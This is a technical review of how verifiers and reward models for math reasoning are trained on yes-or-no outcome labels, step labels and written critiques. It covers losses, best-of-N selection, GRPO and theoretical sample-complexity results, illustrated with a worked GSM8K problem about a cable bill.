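# Yes-or-no labels and written critiques as training signals for verifiers and reward models

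## What verifiers are and how they are trained

A verifier is a language model trained to judge whether another model's work is correct. The work is usually a step-by-step solution to a mathematics problem, because many mathematics problems have known answers. Researchers call the model that writes the solutions the policy.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) popularised the approach in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They observed that a language model seldom recovers from a mistake partway through a solution. In a hundred attempts, though, the same model will often write at least one correct solution, and recognising a correct solution ought to be easier than producing one. On GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems released with the paper, adding a verifier helped about as much as making the language model thirty times larger.

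Since then researchers have trained most verifiers on yes-or-no labels, which mark a solution, or one step of it, as right or wrong without giving a reason. The alternative is a critique, which is written feedback that assesses the solution step by step and explains each judgement. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics*, argue that yes-or-no labels make training inefficient because they leave out the reasons for the errors. That is plausible but not obvious, since a verifier trained on a great many labelled solutions might learn the reasons from the labels alone.

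Verifiers have three main uses. The oldest is to pick one of many solutions that the policy writes. The second is to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where an algorithm makes the policy more likely to write solutions that earn high rewards. Researchers often call a verifier in either of these roles a reward model. The third is to filter training data. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes a simple version called rejection sampling fine-tuning, in which the policy writes several solutions to each problem, the trainer discards those with wrong answers, and the policy learns to imitate the rest. Here the trainer can check each solution by comparing its answer with the known one, but a trained verifier is necessary when nobody knows the answer or when the reasoning matters as well as the result.

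### One solution, three kinds of feedback

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) includes a GSM8K problem in which one small mistake makes the final answer wrong. Tim replaces his $60 cable package with streaming. Netflix costs him $10 a month. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each, but he gets 20% off by bundling them. How much does he save? The bundle costs $16, so streaming costs $26 in total and Tim saves $34. The policy's solution gave $42. That solution appears below in four steps, with the step labels and critique it would receive. The comment on step 2 is based on the one the paper's verifier wrote, and the other comments are illustrative.

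| Step | Solution | Step label | Critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tim pays $60 for cable. | 1 | Correct; the problem gives this price. |
| 2 | Netflix is $10 and the bundle is $10 × 80% = $8. | 0 | Wrong. The $10 price is for each service, so the pair costs $20 before the discount and $16 after it. |
| 3 | Streaming costs $10 + $8 = $18. | 0 | The sum is right but uses the wrong $8. It should be $10 + $16 = $26. |
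| 4 | He saves $60 − $18 = $42. | 0 | The wrong total carries over. He saves $60 − $26 = $34. |

The outcome label is a single 0 for the whole solution, so a learner cannot tell from it whether the error is in the discount, the addition, the subtraction or the reading of the problem. The step labels narrow the error down to step 2, where the arithmetic is correct, and the critique traces it to the word "each".

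The same example can illustrate two complications. Suppose the policy had made a second mistake in step 3 and added $10 and $8 to get $26. The solution would then have ended at $34 and received an outcome label of 1. Researchers call a solution with a correct final answer and at least one wrong step a false-positive solution. A critique can also reach the right verdict for a false reason. If it rejected step 2 by claiming that 80% of $10 is not $8, it would be an unsound critique.

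### Where the labels come from

Outcome labels can be produced without a human reading the reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from their policy and labelled a solution correct if its final answer matched the reference answer, and incorrect otherwise. They noted that some solutions with flawed reasoning would still reach the right answer and be labelled correct.

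Step labels originally came from people. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) gave annotators the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to find the first step with a major mistake. A major mistake was either incorrect information or a step that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Every step before it was labeled "correct", and that step and everything after it "incorrect". The team removed about a fifth of the data, mostly because annotators agreed poorly, which left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels. Answer matching can produce far more labels than this overnight.

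The rule about later steps is a convention. Annotators need one for cases like step 3 of Tim's solution, which correctly adds ten and eight to get eighteen. Whether the step counts as correct depends on whether the annotator judges the addition or the claim about Tim's bill.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, took the people out. Their method gives each step a Monte Carlo label, which estimates how promising the step is by trying it out. A second model, the completer, starts from the end of step *i* and writes *N* continuations through to a final answer. The hard version of the label is 1 if any continuation reaches the reference answer and 0 if none does. The soft version is the share that reach it:

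$$y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

where $a_j$ is the answer of continuation *j* and $a^*$ is the reference answer. Wang, Li and colleagues used eight continuations per step and labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to problems from MATH, a harder set drawn from high-school competitions.

Suppose six of the eight continuations from step 1 of Tim's solution reach the correct answer, $34. The soft label is then 0.75 and the hard label is 1. Step 2 is wrong, and most continuations from it will carry the $8 forward and end at $42. But if one goes back, reprices the bundle and reaches $34, step 2 gets a soft label of 0.125 and a hard label of 1. A Monte Carlo label measures whether the completer can still reach the correct answer from a step. This usually matches whether the step is correct, but not always, and the mismatches are one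 source of errors in the labels.

People can also write critiques, but language models write most of those used in training. Zhang and colleagues note that keeping only the critiques whose final verdict matches the outcome label lets many bad ones through, because a random guess is right half the time. They therefore also showed the critique-writing model a reference solution.

### Training on a label and training on a critique

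One of the two verifier designs is the scoring verifier, which papers usually call discriminative. It reads the problem and the solution in one pass and outputs a number. A scoring verifier that gives one score to the whole solution is an outcome reward model (ORM), and one that scores each step is a process reward model (PRM).

Both learn by minimising binary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the label. For an ORM with outcome label $y$ (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) and score $r$ between 0 and 1, the loss on one solution is

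$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORM}} = -\big[\,y \log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)\,\big].$$

For a PRM the same expression runs over the $K$ steps, each with its own label and score:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRM}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[\,y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\,\big].$$

(*Math-Shepherd* and the paper by Gao and colleagues both print these formulas without the leading minus sign. Taken literally, minimising their version would reward the worst possible verifier.)

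The scoring verifier that Zhang and colleagues trained for comparison gave Tim's solution a score of 0.999, which means near-certainty that it was correct. If the solution had been a training example with label 0, the loss would have been −log 0.001, or about 6.9, and the update would have pushed the score down strongly. The size of the push depends only on the label and the score. How the network changes to lower the score depends on the rest of the data. It might learn to attend to the word "each", or to give lower scores to solutions about streaming services.

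Some verifiers learn from comparisons instead. A preference label records which of two responses is better. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual loss as $-\log \sigma(f(u) - f(v))$, where $f$ is the verifier's raw score, $u$ is the preferred response, $v$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ maps the difference to a value between 0 and 1. Like a yes-or-no label, a preference label provides a single bit of feedback without a reason.

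The second design is the generative verifier, which gives its verdict as text. It learns the way language models ordinarily do, by raising the probability of each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a target text. If the target is only the verdict $\ell$, "Yes" or "No", then for problem $x$ and solution $s$ the loss has one term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} = -\log p_\theta(\ell \mid x, s).$$

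If the target is a critique $v$ of $T$ tokens followed by the verdict, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{critique}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(v_t \mid x, s, v_{<t}) \;-\; \log p_\theta(\ell \mid x, s, v).$$

If the model puts all its probability on "Yes" and "No", the first of these losses equals the ORM loss exactly. Turning a scoring verifier into a generative one therefore adds no information by itself. The sum over $v_t$ does add information, because each token of "the $10 price is for each service" now contributes to the gradient. But the model could have predicted many of those tokens anyway, so a 200-token critique does not carry 200 times as much information as a label.

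A verifier trained on critiques also works differently when it is used. It first writes a critique of the solution, then gives a verdict based on both, and the probability it assigns to "Yes" is the score. Zhang and colleagues had their verifier write 32 critiques per solution and averaged the scores. The average for Tim's solution was 0.0015, while the scoring verifier gave it 0.999. They chose this example to illustrate a kind of mistake, so it is little evidence of how often the two designs disagree. Writing critiques takes a good deal of extra computation. Gao and colleagues avoid this by training on critiques first and then on yes-or-no labels, which produces a verifier that outputs only a score.

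*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) traces a shift in how generative verifiers are trained, from imitating written critiques to preference methods and then to reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. In that last setting, a verifier can write its own critiques and receive a reward when its verdict matches the label, so the training signal is again a yes or no.

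### Choosing solutions and measuring verifiers

Best-of-N is the standard way to use a verifier. The policy writes $N$ solutions, the verifier scores them all, and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer. A PRM scores each step, so the step scores must first be combined into one number. Wang, Li and colleagues use the lowest, on the view that a solution is as good as its worst step. More solutions help only up to a point. With the smaller of their two main models, Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy rise until about 400 solutions per problem and then fall, probably because a large enough set will contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

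Self-consistency needs no verifier. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) sampled 40 solutions per problem and took the most common final answer, which raised the score of PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K. The method fails when the policy's most common answer is wrong. If three of five solutions to Tim's problem overlook "each", $42 wins the vote, but a good verifier could still pick one of the other two. One can also combine the methods by adding up the verifier's scores for all the solutions that reach each answer and taking the answer with the largest total.

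Voting needs no training and is hard to beat, so it is the baseline to compare verifiers against. Wang, Li and colleagues drew 256 solutions per problem from a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. On GSM8K, voting reached 88.2%, an ORM 92.6% and their PRM 93.3%. On 500 MATH problems, the figures were 45.4%, 45.3% and 47.0%, so the ORM did not improve on voting there.

Best-of-N accuracy is an indirect measure, since it depends on the policy as well as the verifier and gives full credit for picking a false-positive solution. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, built a direct test out of 3,400 solutions in which human experts had located the earliest error, if there was one. The verifier has to name the earliest wrong step or declare the whole solution sound; for Tim's solution only "step 2" counts. If $A_f$ is its accuracy on flawed solutions and $A_s$ its accuracy on sound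 ones, the ProcessBench F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 A_f A_s}{A_f + A_s}.$$

F1 here is the harmonic mean of a verifier's accuracy on sound solutions and its accuracy on flawed ones, so it falls below the plain average when the two differ. A verifier that approves everything scores 100% on sound solutions and 0% on flawed ones, which gives an F1 of 0. One that scores 80% and 40% has an F1 of about 53%, although the plain average is 60%. Because F1 only measures whether the verifier locates the error, a verifier can score well even if its critiques give unsound reasons for why the step is wrong.

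### From a reward to an update

Reinforcement learning needs a rule for turning rewards into changes in the policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), gives each token an advantage, an estimate of how much better the outcome was than expected at that point. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It also removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than a set fraction, say 20%, from its old value in one round. A second network, the value model, estimates the expected outcome. For language models, it is often about as large as the policy.

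Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, drops the value model. The policy writes a group of $G$ solutions to the same problem, and the advantage of solution $i$ is its reward relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{d},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $d$ is the standard deviation of those rewards.

Suppose the policy samples four solutions to Tim's problem, two ending at $34 with reward 1 and two at $42 with reward 0. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so every token in a $34 solution gets an advantage of +1 and every token in a $42 solution gets −1. The first step of a $42 solution is correct, but it gets the same −1 as the faulty second step. Averaging corrects this because the same first step also gets +1 in solutions that succeed, but it requires many samples. If all four solutions are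 wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the group provides no training signal.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) attributes the difficulty of credit assignment to the sparsity of outcome rewards, which are zero at every token except the last. A PRM can spread the reward over the steps. In the process version of GRPO, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised step rewards from its own step onwards, so a token is credited only for its own step and later ones. However, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), process rewards are harder to collect and easier for a policy to exploit when they are badly specified. Plain answer checking is still used, for example in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which takes its reward from a rule-based check.

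Both algorithms take numbers as input and can't use a written critique directly. A critique can therefore help the policy only by making the verifier's score more accurate or by being added to the policy's input as text. Whether critiques are worth producing depends partly on what yes-or-no labels leave out, and how much of that a verifier recovers anyway when trained on enough labels. It also depends on whether critiques supply the missing information usefully, given that they cost more to produce and that the models writing most of them can give the wrong reasons for a verdict.

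## Theory: how much a yes-or-no label can teach

### Counting bits

Information theory sets a ceiling on what a label can teach. It measures a message by the uncertainty it removes, in bits, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. If a share $p$ of the policy's solutions is correct, an outcome label carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This comes to 1 bit when half the solutions are correct and about 0.47 bits when 90% are, because a learner could have guessed most of those labels.

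The location of the first error can carry more information than a single yes-or-no label. In an eight-step solution, the first error can be at any of the eight steps or absent, so its location carries up to $\log_2 9$, or about 3.2 bits. Labeling all eight steps provides no more than that if annotators mark every step after the first mistake as incorrect, because only nine label patterns are then possible.

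Suppose an incorrect eight-step solution has exactly one wrong step, and each step is equally likely to be wrong. The label "incorrect" then leaves $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of uncertainty about which step it is. The average uncertainty over a dataset is lower, because correct solutions have no error to locate. If half the solutions are correct, identifying the wrong step, or reporting that there is none, gives an average of 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 bits per solution, of which the outcome label provides 1. If 90% are correct, the total is 0.77 bits, of which the outcome label provides 0.47.

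A learner sees many solutions, though, and can combine their labels. Suppose a policy has eight techniques, one of them faulty. If each solution uses four at random, each outcome label rules out about half of the techniques that could still be at fault, so a handful of labels is enough to find the faulty one. If every solution uses all eight, every label is "incorrect", and the labels can't identify the faulty technique no matter how many there are. Much of the theory is about which of these situations a learner is in.

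A critique can be as long as its writer likes, so it has room for far more than 3 bits. But random words have high entropy too. The extra bits help only if they are true and bear on the verdict. Suppose a critic names one of the eight steps as the wrong one and is right 60% of the time, with its mistakes spread evenly over the other seven steps. The critic's choice then carries

$$3 - H(0.6) - 0.4\log_2 7 \approx 0.9$$

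bits, less than a third of what a perfect critic would supply. At 12.5% accuracy it carries nothing, and a learner that trusts it will learn falsehoods. A true remark about the solution's neat layout is equally useless to a verifier. (Noise in yes-or-no labels reduces their information in the same way.)

### When outcome labels are enough

Most of the formal results come from the theory of reinforcement learning. In its terms, a state is the problem plus the work so far, an action is the next step, and the horizon $H$ is the number of steps. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares process supervision, where the dataset records a reward for every step, with outcome supervision, where it records only the sum of those rewards.

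Their method for outcome data is simple. From a class $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions, the learner picks the one whose step rewards add up most nearly to the observed totals, by least squares. It then treats the fitted step rewards as if someone had observed them. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every policy $\pi$,

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

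Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's true expected reward, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the estimate from the fitted function, and $n$ is the number of labelled solutions. The coefficient $C(\pi)$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often $\pi$ reaches a pair to how often the policy that produced the data did. If $\pi$ takes some step ten times as often as the data-producing policy, $C(\pi)$ is at least 10, and the same guarantee requires at least ten times as much data as it would with perfect coverage.

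The main obstacle to such a result is that errors can cancel. A fitted function could overrate step 2 by 0.3, underrate step 5 by 0.3, and still match every total. The proof handles this with the Markov property, which says that what happens next depends only on the current state. If many beginnings lead into a state and many endings lead out of it, each beginning occurs with many different endings, so an error that varies across beginnings cannot cancel against the errors in all those endings. The fitted function must therefore be nearly right about the totals of beginnings and of endings wherever the data are plentiful, and the argument loses only a factor that grows polynomially with $H$.

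Outcome supervision is thus no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in the horizon $H$. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated more exactly how much more data outcome supervision needs. When coverage is good, a learner with outcome data needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ solutions to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, while the known lower bound with step rewards is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. No algorithm can avoid the extra factor of $H$. A 20-step solution therefore requires roughly 20 times as much data, which is a lot if data are scarce but far from an exponential increase. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar factor for a learner that collects its own data while learning.

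The proof relies on different solutions passing through the same states. If the state is the text so far, two written solutions that differ in one early word share no states after it. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when each action is a token, their coverage condition essentially reduces to coverage of whole solutions. Such coverage is hard to achieve. If a better policy is twice as likely as the old one to write the right step at each of 20 steps, it is $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as likely to write the whole correct solution. The theorem is useful for language models only to the extent that one can treat different wordings of the same content as one state.

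In the same paper, Jia and colleagues prove that using Q-values as step rewards can lead to a suboptimal policy. A step's Q-value is the chance of eventual success after taking it, which is what a soft Monte Carlo label estimates. Advantages, which here are the changes in that chance, do not have this problem. In the earlier example of Tim's cable bill, the soft label fell from 0.75 after step 1 to 0.125 after step 2, so step 2 would get a reward of −0.625. In such a case, the advantages along a solution add up to its final outcome minus the chance of success at the start. That starting chance is the same for every solution to the problem, so maximising the total of the advantages is the same as maximising the outcome.

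### When they are not

The other weak point is the assumption that the outcome is the sum of the step marks. A solution with seven good steps out of eight does not usually get seven-eighths of the credit, because one wrong step tends to spoil the rest. The outcome is therefore closer to the product of the step marks than to their sum.

Ren and Xie prove that if a solution succeeds only when all $H$ of its steps do, a learner with outcome labels may need on the order of $2^H$ solutions, even when the coverage coefficient is at most 2. For example, if each of 20 steps is a choice between a right and a wrong option, and the policy behind the data chose at random, only about one solution in a million gets every step right. All the others receive the same 0, so the learner can tell almost nothing about where they went wrong. By Ren and Xie's bound, it needs at least 262,000 solutions before it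 can expect to come within 1/8 of the best policy. If each choice were marked separately, the learner could identify all 20 right options from a single solution.

A yes-or-no outcome can be made to fit the additive framework by giving every step but the last a reward of zero. The theorem of Jia and colleagues then applies again, but only because the step rewards no longer contain any information beyond the outcome.

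Ren and Xie's result is a worst case, and how much it matters depends on the policy. A policy that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete about 12% of its 20-step solutions without error, so its outcome labels vary and a learner can compare the successes with the failures. The exponential worst case applies to problems so hard that the policy almost never succeeds, and those are also the problems where a better training signal would be most valuable.

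Learning from outcomes alone can take far more attempts than learning from step rewards, even in problems with only two steps. Chen and colleagues construct two-step problems in which the reward depends on $d$ unknown parameters. A learner needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts with step rewards, but exponentially many in $d$ with outcomes alone. This is consistent with their positive result, which depends on coverage and implies that coverage in these problems must be exponentially bad. The construction shows that a simple reward function cannot be relied on to make up for poor coverage when the learner sees only the total reward.

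Labels on parts of a solution fall between one label on the whole solution and a label on every step. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) studies a learner that receives a noisy yes or no for each of $m$ equal segments. The chance of a yes follows an S-shaped curve in the segment's total reward, so where the curve is flat, one more good step barely changes that chance. The paper's upper bound on the learner's losses contains the factor $\exp(Hr_{\max}/2m)$, where $H$ is the number of steps and $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible step reward. A matching lower bound shows that some exponential dependence on segment length is unavoidable. If $Hr_{\max}$ is 20, the factor is about 22,000 for one label on the whole solution and about 12 for four labels on its quarters. In this setting, a few intermediate labels would give most of the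 benefit of labeling every step.

Two other works from 2026 argue for a separation on different grounds. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, studies how the effect of an early step fades by the time the outcome arrives. Let $\Delta^2$ measure how differently a good and a bad version of step $t$ leave the state just after it, and suppose that each later step preserves at most a fraction $\eta$ of that difference. To tell the two versions apart from outcomes, with total error probability at most $\varepsilon$, one needs

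$$n \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

outcomes whenever the remaining signal is weak. With a million outcomes and $\Delta^2 = 0.1$, one can judge steps up to about 110 steps before the end if $\eta$ is 0.9, but only about 32 if it is 0.7.

The result depends on the assumption that $\eta$ is below 1, so that every step makes good and bad beginnings harder to tell apart. Emadi notes that this puts the problem outside the regime of Jia and colleagues, because the coverage coefficient then grows exponentially with the horizon. Given the assumption, the result is well established, since the proof applies a standard inequality about information loss and a worked example attains the same rate. It is much less certain that mathematical reasoning loses information this quickly. A wrong total in step 2 is usually still wrong in step 20, and if the policy makes few new mistakes,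 the outcome will still reflect it. The bound also covers only tests that rely on outcome labels. A verifier that can read the step and can already do some arithmetic has another way to find the mistake.

In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) makes the more modest claim that training a verifier on solutions of $n$ steps requires about $n/\ln n$ times as many examples with outcome supervision as with process supervision, or 6.7 times as many for 20 steps. The key assumption is "chain non-redundancy", meaning that two policies can produce the same distribution of final answers while reasoning differently. The assumption is plausible, and a gap of this size would be compatible with the result of Jia and colleagues, which allows polynomial factors.

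The thesis's proof does not establish the claimed saving of $n/\ln n$. With $T$ training examples and a complexity term $d$, it gives an upper bound of $d\,n\ln(T/n)/T$ on the error under process supervision and a lower bound of $d\,n\ln T/T$ under outcome supervision. For large $T$ these bounds are nearly the same, so their ratio is close to 1. Guo also concedes that $d$ is so large for a real language model that the bounds are vacuous at practical training sizes. The thesis reports a measured saving similar in size to the claimed one, but the theorem is better treated as a conjecture.

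### Learning to find the first error

Most of these results concern training a policy. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) instead study how many examples it takes to learn a verifier that finds the first faulty step in a solution, in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The learner receives random solutions, each marked as correct or with the location of its first error. It has a set $\mathcal{H}$ of candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect, and picks any candidate that makes no mistakes on the training data.

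A simple argument shows that this works. A candidate that errs on at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of solutions gets through $m$ random examples unscathed with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. Adding up that risk over all the candidates shows that

$$m = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

examples are enough to keep the error below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. With a million candidates and both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ at 5%, that is about 340 solutions. For infinite classes, the number of candidates gives way to the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the candidates can label in every possible way. Solution length then enters only through its logarithm.

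The same argument would work with yes-or-no labels on whole solutions if the aim were only a yes-or-no verdict, provided that the labels judged the reasoning and not just the final answer. So this bound does not show that error locations are necessary for a good verdict. Locations do eliminate candidate verifiers faster in some cases. For example, a verifier that rejects Tim's solution because of step 4 agrees with a "no" label on the whole solution and remains a candidate, but a label that points to step 2 rules it out.

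The guarantee holds only for solutions like those in the training data. If a policy keeps revising its work until the verifier accepts it, the accepted solutions are no longer a random sample, and the error rate on them could be anything. Balcan and colleagues therefore also study verifiers that never accept a faulty solution. When the training data contain one random correct solution per problem, and the verifier must still accept most correct solutions, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to $|\mathcal{H}|$. With a million candidates, the learner might need something like a million examples instead of 340. The number grows only with the logarithm of $|\mathcal{H}|$ if each problem has only a few correct solutions and the learner sees them all.

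*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, relaxes the requirement of perfection. It distinguishes accepting a wrong step from rejecting a right one and finds the best possible trade-off between the two. For some classes of verifiers, tolerating one more wrong acceptance removes an arbitrarily large number of wrong rejections. The paper also proves that the source of the training solutions can matter. A learner that studies only records of an expert verifier at work may accept far more wrong steps than one that is corrected on its own interactions with the policy, because a single mistaken rejection can prompt the policy to write something that never appeared in the expert's records. This benefit comes from labelling new interactions rather than from more detailed labels, so a fixed dataset of written critiques would not provide it.

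### When language is exponentially faster

None of these results covers feedback in words, but *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) gives a theory that does. In its setting, an agent acts repeatedly, never sees its reward, and receives text after each attempt. The agent starts with a set of hypotheses about the task and discards those inconsistent with the text.

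Their main example is a problem with one correct solution of $L$ steps, each chosen from $|S|$ possibilities, like a combination lock. They measure difficulty by the "transfer eluder dimension", which is roughly the longest run of attempts in which the feedback so far still leaves the reward of the next attempt uncertain. The table gives its order of growth and the approximate number of attempts for eight steps with ten possibilities each.

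| Feedback after each attempt | Difficulty | Eight steps, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether every step is correct | $\lvert S\rvert^L$ | 100,000,000 |
| The first wrong step | $\lvert S\rvert L$ | 80 |
| The first wrong step and its correction | $L$ | 8 |
| The whole correct solution | constant | 1 |

If the agent only gets a yes or no for the whole solution, it has to try combinations without knowing which positions are right. If it is told where the first mistake is, it can solve one position at a time, with at most ten tries for each. If it is given the correction, it doesn't have to search at all.

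The exponential gain, from a hundred million to 80, comes from knowing where the error is, which a step label shows without any words. A critique also gives the correction, which reduces the number by another factor of ten here. The example is therefore a strong argument for step-level feedback over outcome labels and a weaker one for critiques over step labels. The gain from corrections could still be very large in practice, because there are far more than ten ways to write the next step of a proof.

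The theory assumes that the agent knows how each hypothesis determines the reward and can tell whether a hypothesis fits the feedback. It also assumes that the feedback is unbiased, meaning that the true hypothesis fits it on average at least as well as any other. Noisy critiques can meet this condition, but not if the critic regularly blames the wrong step. Xu and colleagues' measure of difficulty is infinite when the feedback is random text. They prove that when the feedback distinguishes between hypotheses that imply different rewards, this measure is no larger than the standard one for learning from rewards.

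That measure gives only an upper bound on how hard a problem is to learn. A problem can be easy even when the measure is infinite, for instance when the feedback names the best action but reveals nothing about the rewards. The exponential gap in the lock example is still real, because an agent told only "no" has to keep guessing. The paper's main experiments, on Battleship and Minesweeper, compare its algorithm with ordinary prompting. They test how well the algorithm uses feedback, but don't measure how much language improves on a reward alone.

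### What the theorems leave out

The most important omission is pretraining. The exponential results describe learners that start with many possibilities and no information about which are plausible. A language model pretrained on some mathematics may assign substantial probability to only two options at each of the eight steps. Opening the lock then takes up to 256 attempts with yes-or-no feedback, 16 with the location of the first error, and 8 with corrections. The three kinds of feedback rank in the same order, but the advantage of richer feedback shrinks from a factor of millions to 32.

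The counting bound for verifiers greatly overestimates how many labels large networks need. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has so many possible settings that the formula gives about 220 billion labelled solutions to reach 5% error, but real verifiers learn from a tiny fraction of that.

In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier that writes out its reasoning, marks each step and gives an overall verdict. They rewarded it when its verdict matched the outcome label and never corrected its step marks. Training on 3,200 labelled solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter model's F1 score on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2. Those labels contain at most 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of plain text, so they can hardly have taught the model to check mathematics. It must have had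 most of the ability already, and the training made it use that ability more reliably.

Fan and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Let $Z$ be the verifier's written reasoning, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ the true outcome, and $R$ what the model has worked out before it writes anything. If its verdict is wrong with probability $P_e$, then

$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H(P_e) - H(D \mid Y,R).$$

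The left side is the information the reasoning contains about the step labels. It has to be positive if the outcome is hard to guess at first, the final verdict is usually right, and the step labels nearly determine the outcome. But a yes-or-no outcome has at most 1 bit of uncertainty, so the guarantee can never exceed 1 bit. Locating the first error among eight steps can take 3.2 bits, and the rest has to come from what the model has already learned.

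The inequality also indicates where the method should do badly. If the model can predict the outcome from surface features, it doesn't have to check the steps. If bad steps often lead to good outcomes, a correct verdict requires little information about the steps. The results on agent tasks, where success depends less on each action, fit this explanation. On these tasks, the same model's accuracy at finding the first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%.

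The theory covers wrong critiques less well. Xu and colleagues allow for small errors in the feedback, but a model that writes critiques can repeatedly make the same mistake, such as overlooking the word "each" in every problem like Tim's. More critiques from that model would reinforce the mistake. An outcome label based on a trusted answer carries less information, but it is not affected by the critic's misunderstandings.

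The theorems also leave out the difficulty of optimisation. They assume that the learner can find the best-fitting reward function, or a verifier with no training errors, among all the candidates. Chen and colleagues describe one step of their main algorithm as computationally inefficient, and gradient descent is not guaranteed to find such a solution. Critiques could therefore help even where outcome labels contain enough information in principle. Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap between outcome and process supervision in practice probably reflects the limits of current algorithms. If so, critiques might be useful mainly because they reduce the need for a search that gradient descent does badly.

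## Studies of the labels themselves: what they miss and get wrong

A yes-or-no label can be correct but uninformative, like the 0 on Tim's solution, which doesn't show where the mistake is. It can also be wrong, like the 1 that the same solution would have received if a second mistake had brought the answer back to $34. Correcting labels fixes only the wrong ones, so the uninformative ones still need more detail. Researchers often don't separate the two problems, so an experiment in which critiques work better than labels may only show that the labels were wrong.

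### An experiment that separates the two faults

In 2023 the case for step labels was still weak. Uesato and colleagues had found that step labels and outcome labels led to similar final-answer error rates on GSM8K, although step labels needed less data. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used the harder MATH problems and far more labels. Its dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions. A PRM fine-tuned from GPT-4 on this data chose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and solved 78.2% of them, more than either voting or an ORM. On 234 questions from recent American science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each, the PRM reached 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and voting 61.3%.

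This comparison doesn't isolate the labels, because the ORM trained on different solutions and about ten times as many of them. The team therefore ran a second experiment with smaller models, using the large PRM in place of human labelers. They drew between 1 and 200 solutions per problem and trained verifiers on identical solutions with three sets of labels:

- outcome labels from checking the final answer
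- outcome labels from the large PRM, which count a solution as correct only if every step passes
- step labels from the large PRM, up to and including the first wrong step

Step labels gave the best results at every data size, and the large PRM's outcome labels gave better results than labels from answer checking. The gap between the two kinds of outcome label comes mostly from false labels. Both give one bit per solution, but the large PRM catches some solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which the answer check accepts. The gap between the large PRM's outcome labels and its step labels comes from missing information, since both are based on the same judgements and the step labels add only the location of the first error. False labels and missing information both made results worse, and the team reduced both without using written critiques.

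The large PRM is an imperfect substitute for ground truth. It labels a step wrong if it assigns more than a 20% chance that the step is bad, a threshold the team chose to offset the model's leniency. Lightman and colleagues also think MATH may exaggerate the false-positive problem, so they consider the large PRM's outcome labels the more relevant baseline, though they invite readers to judge for themselves.

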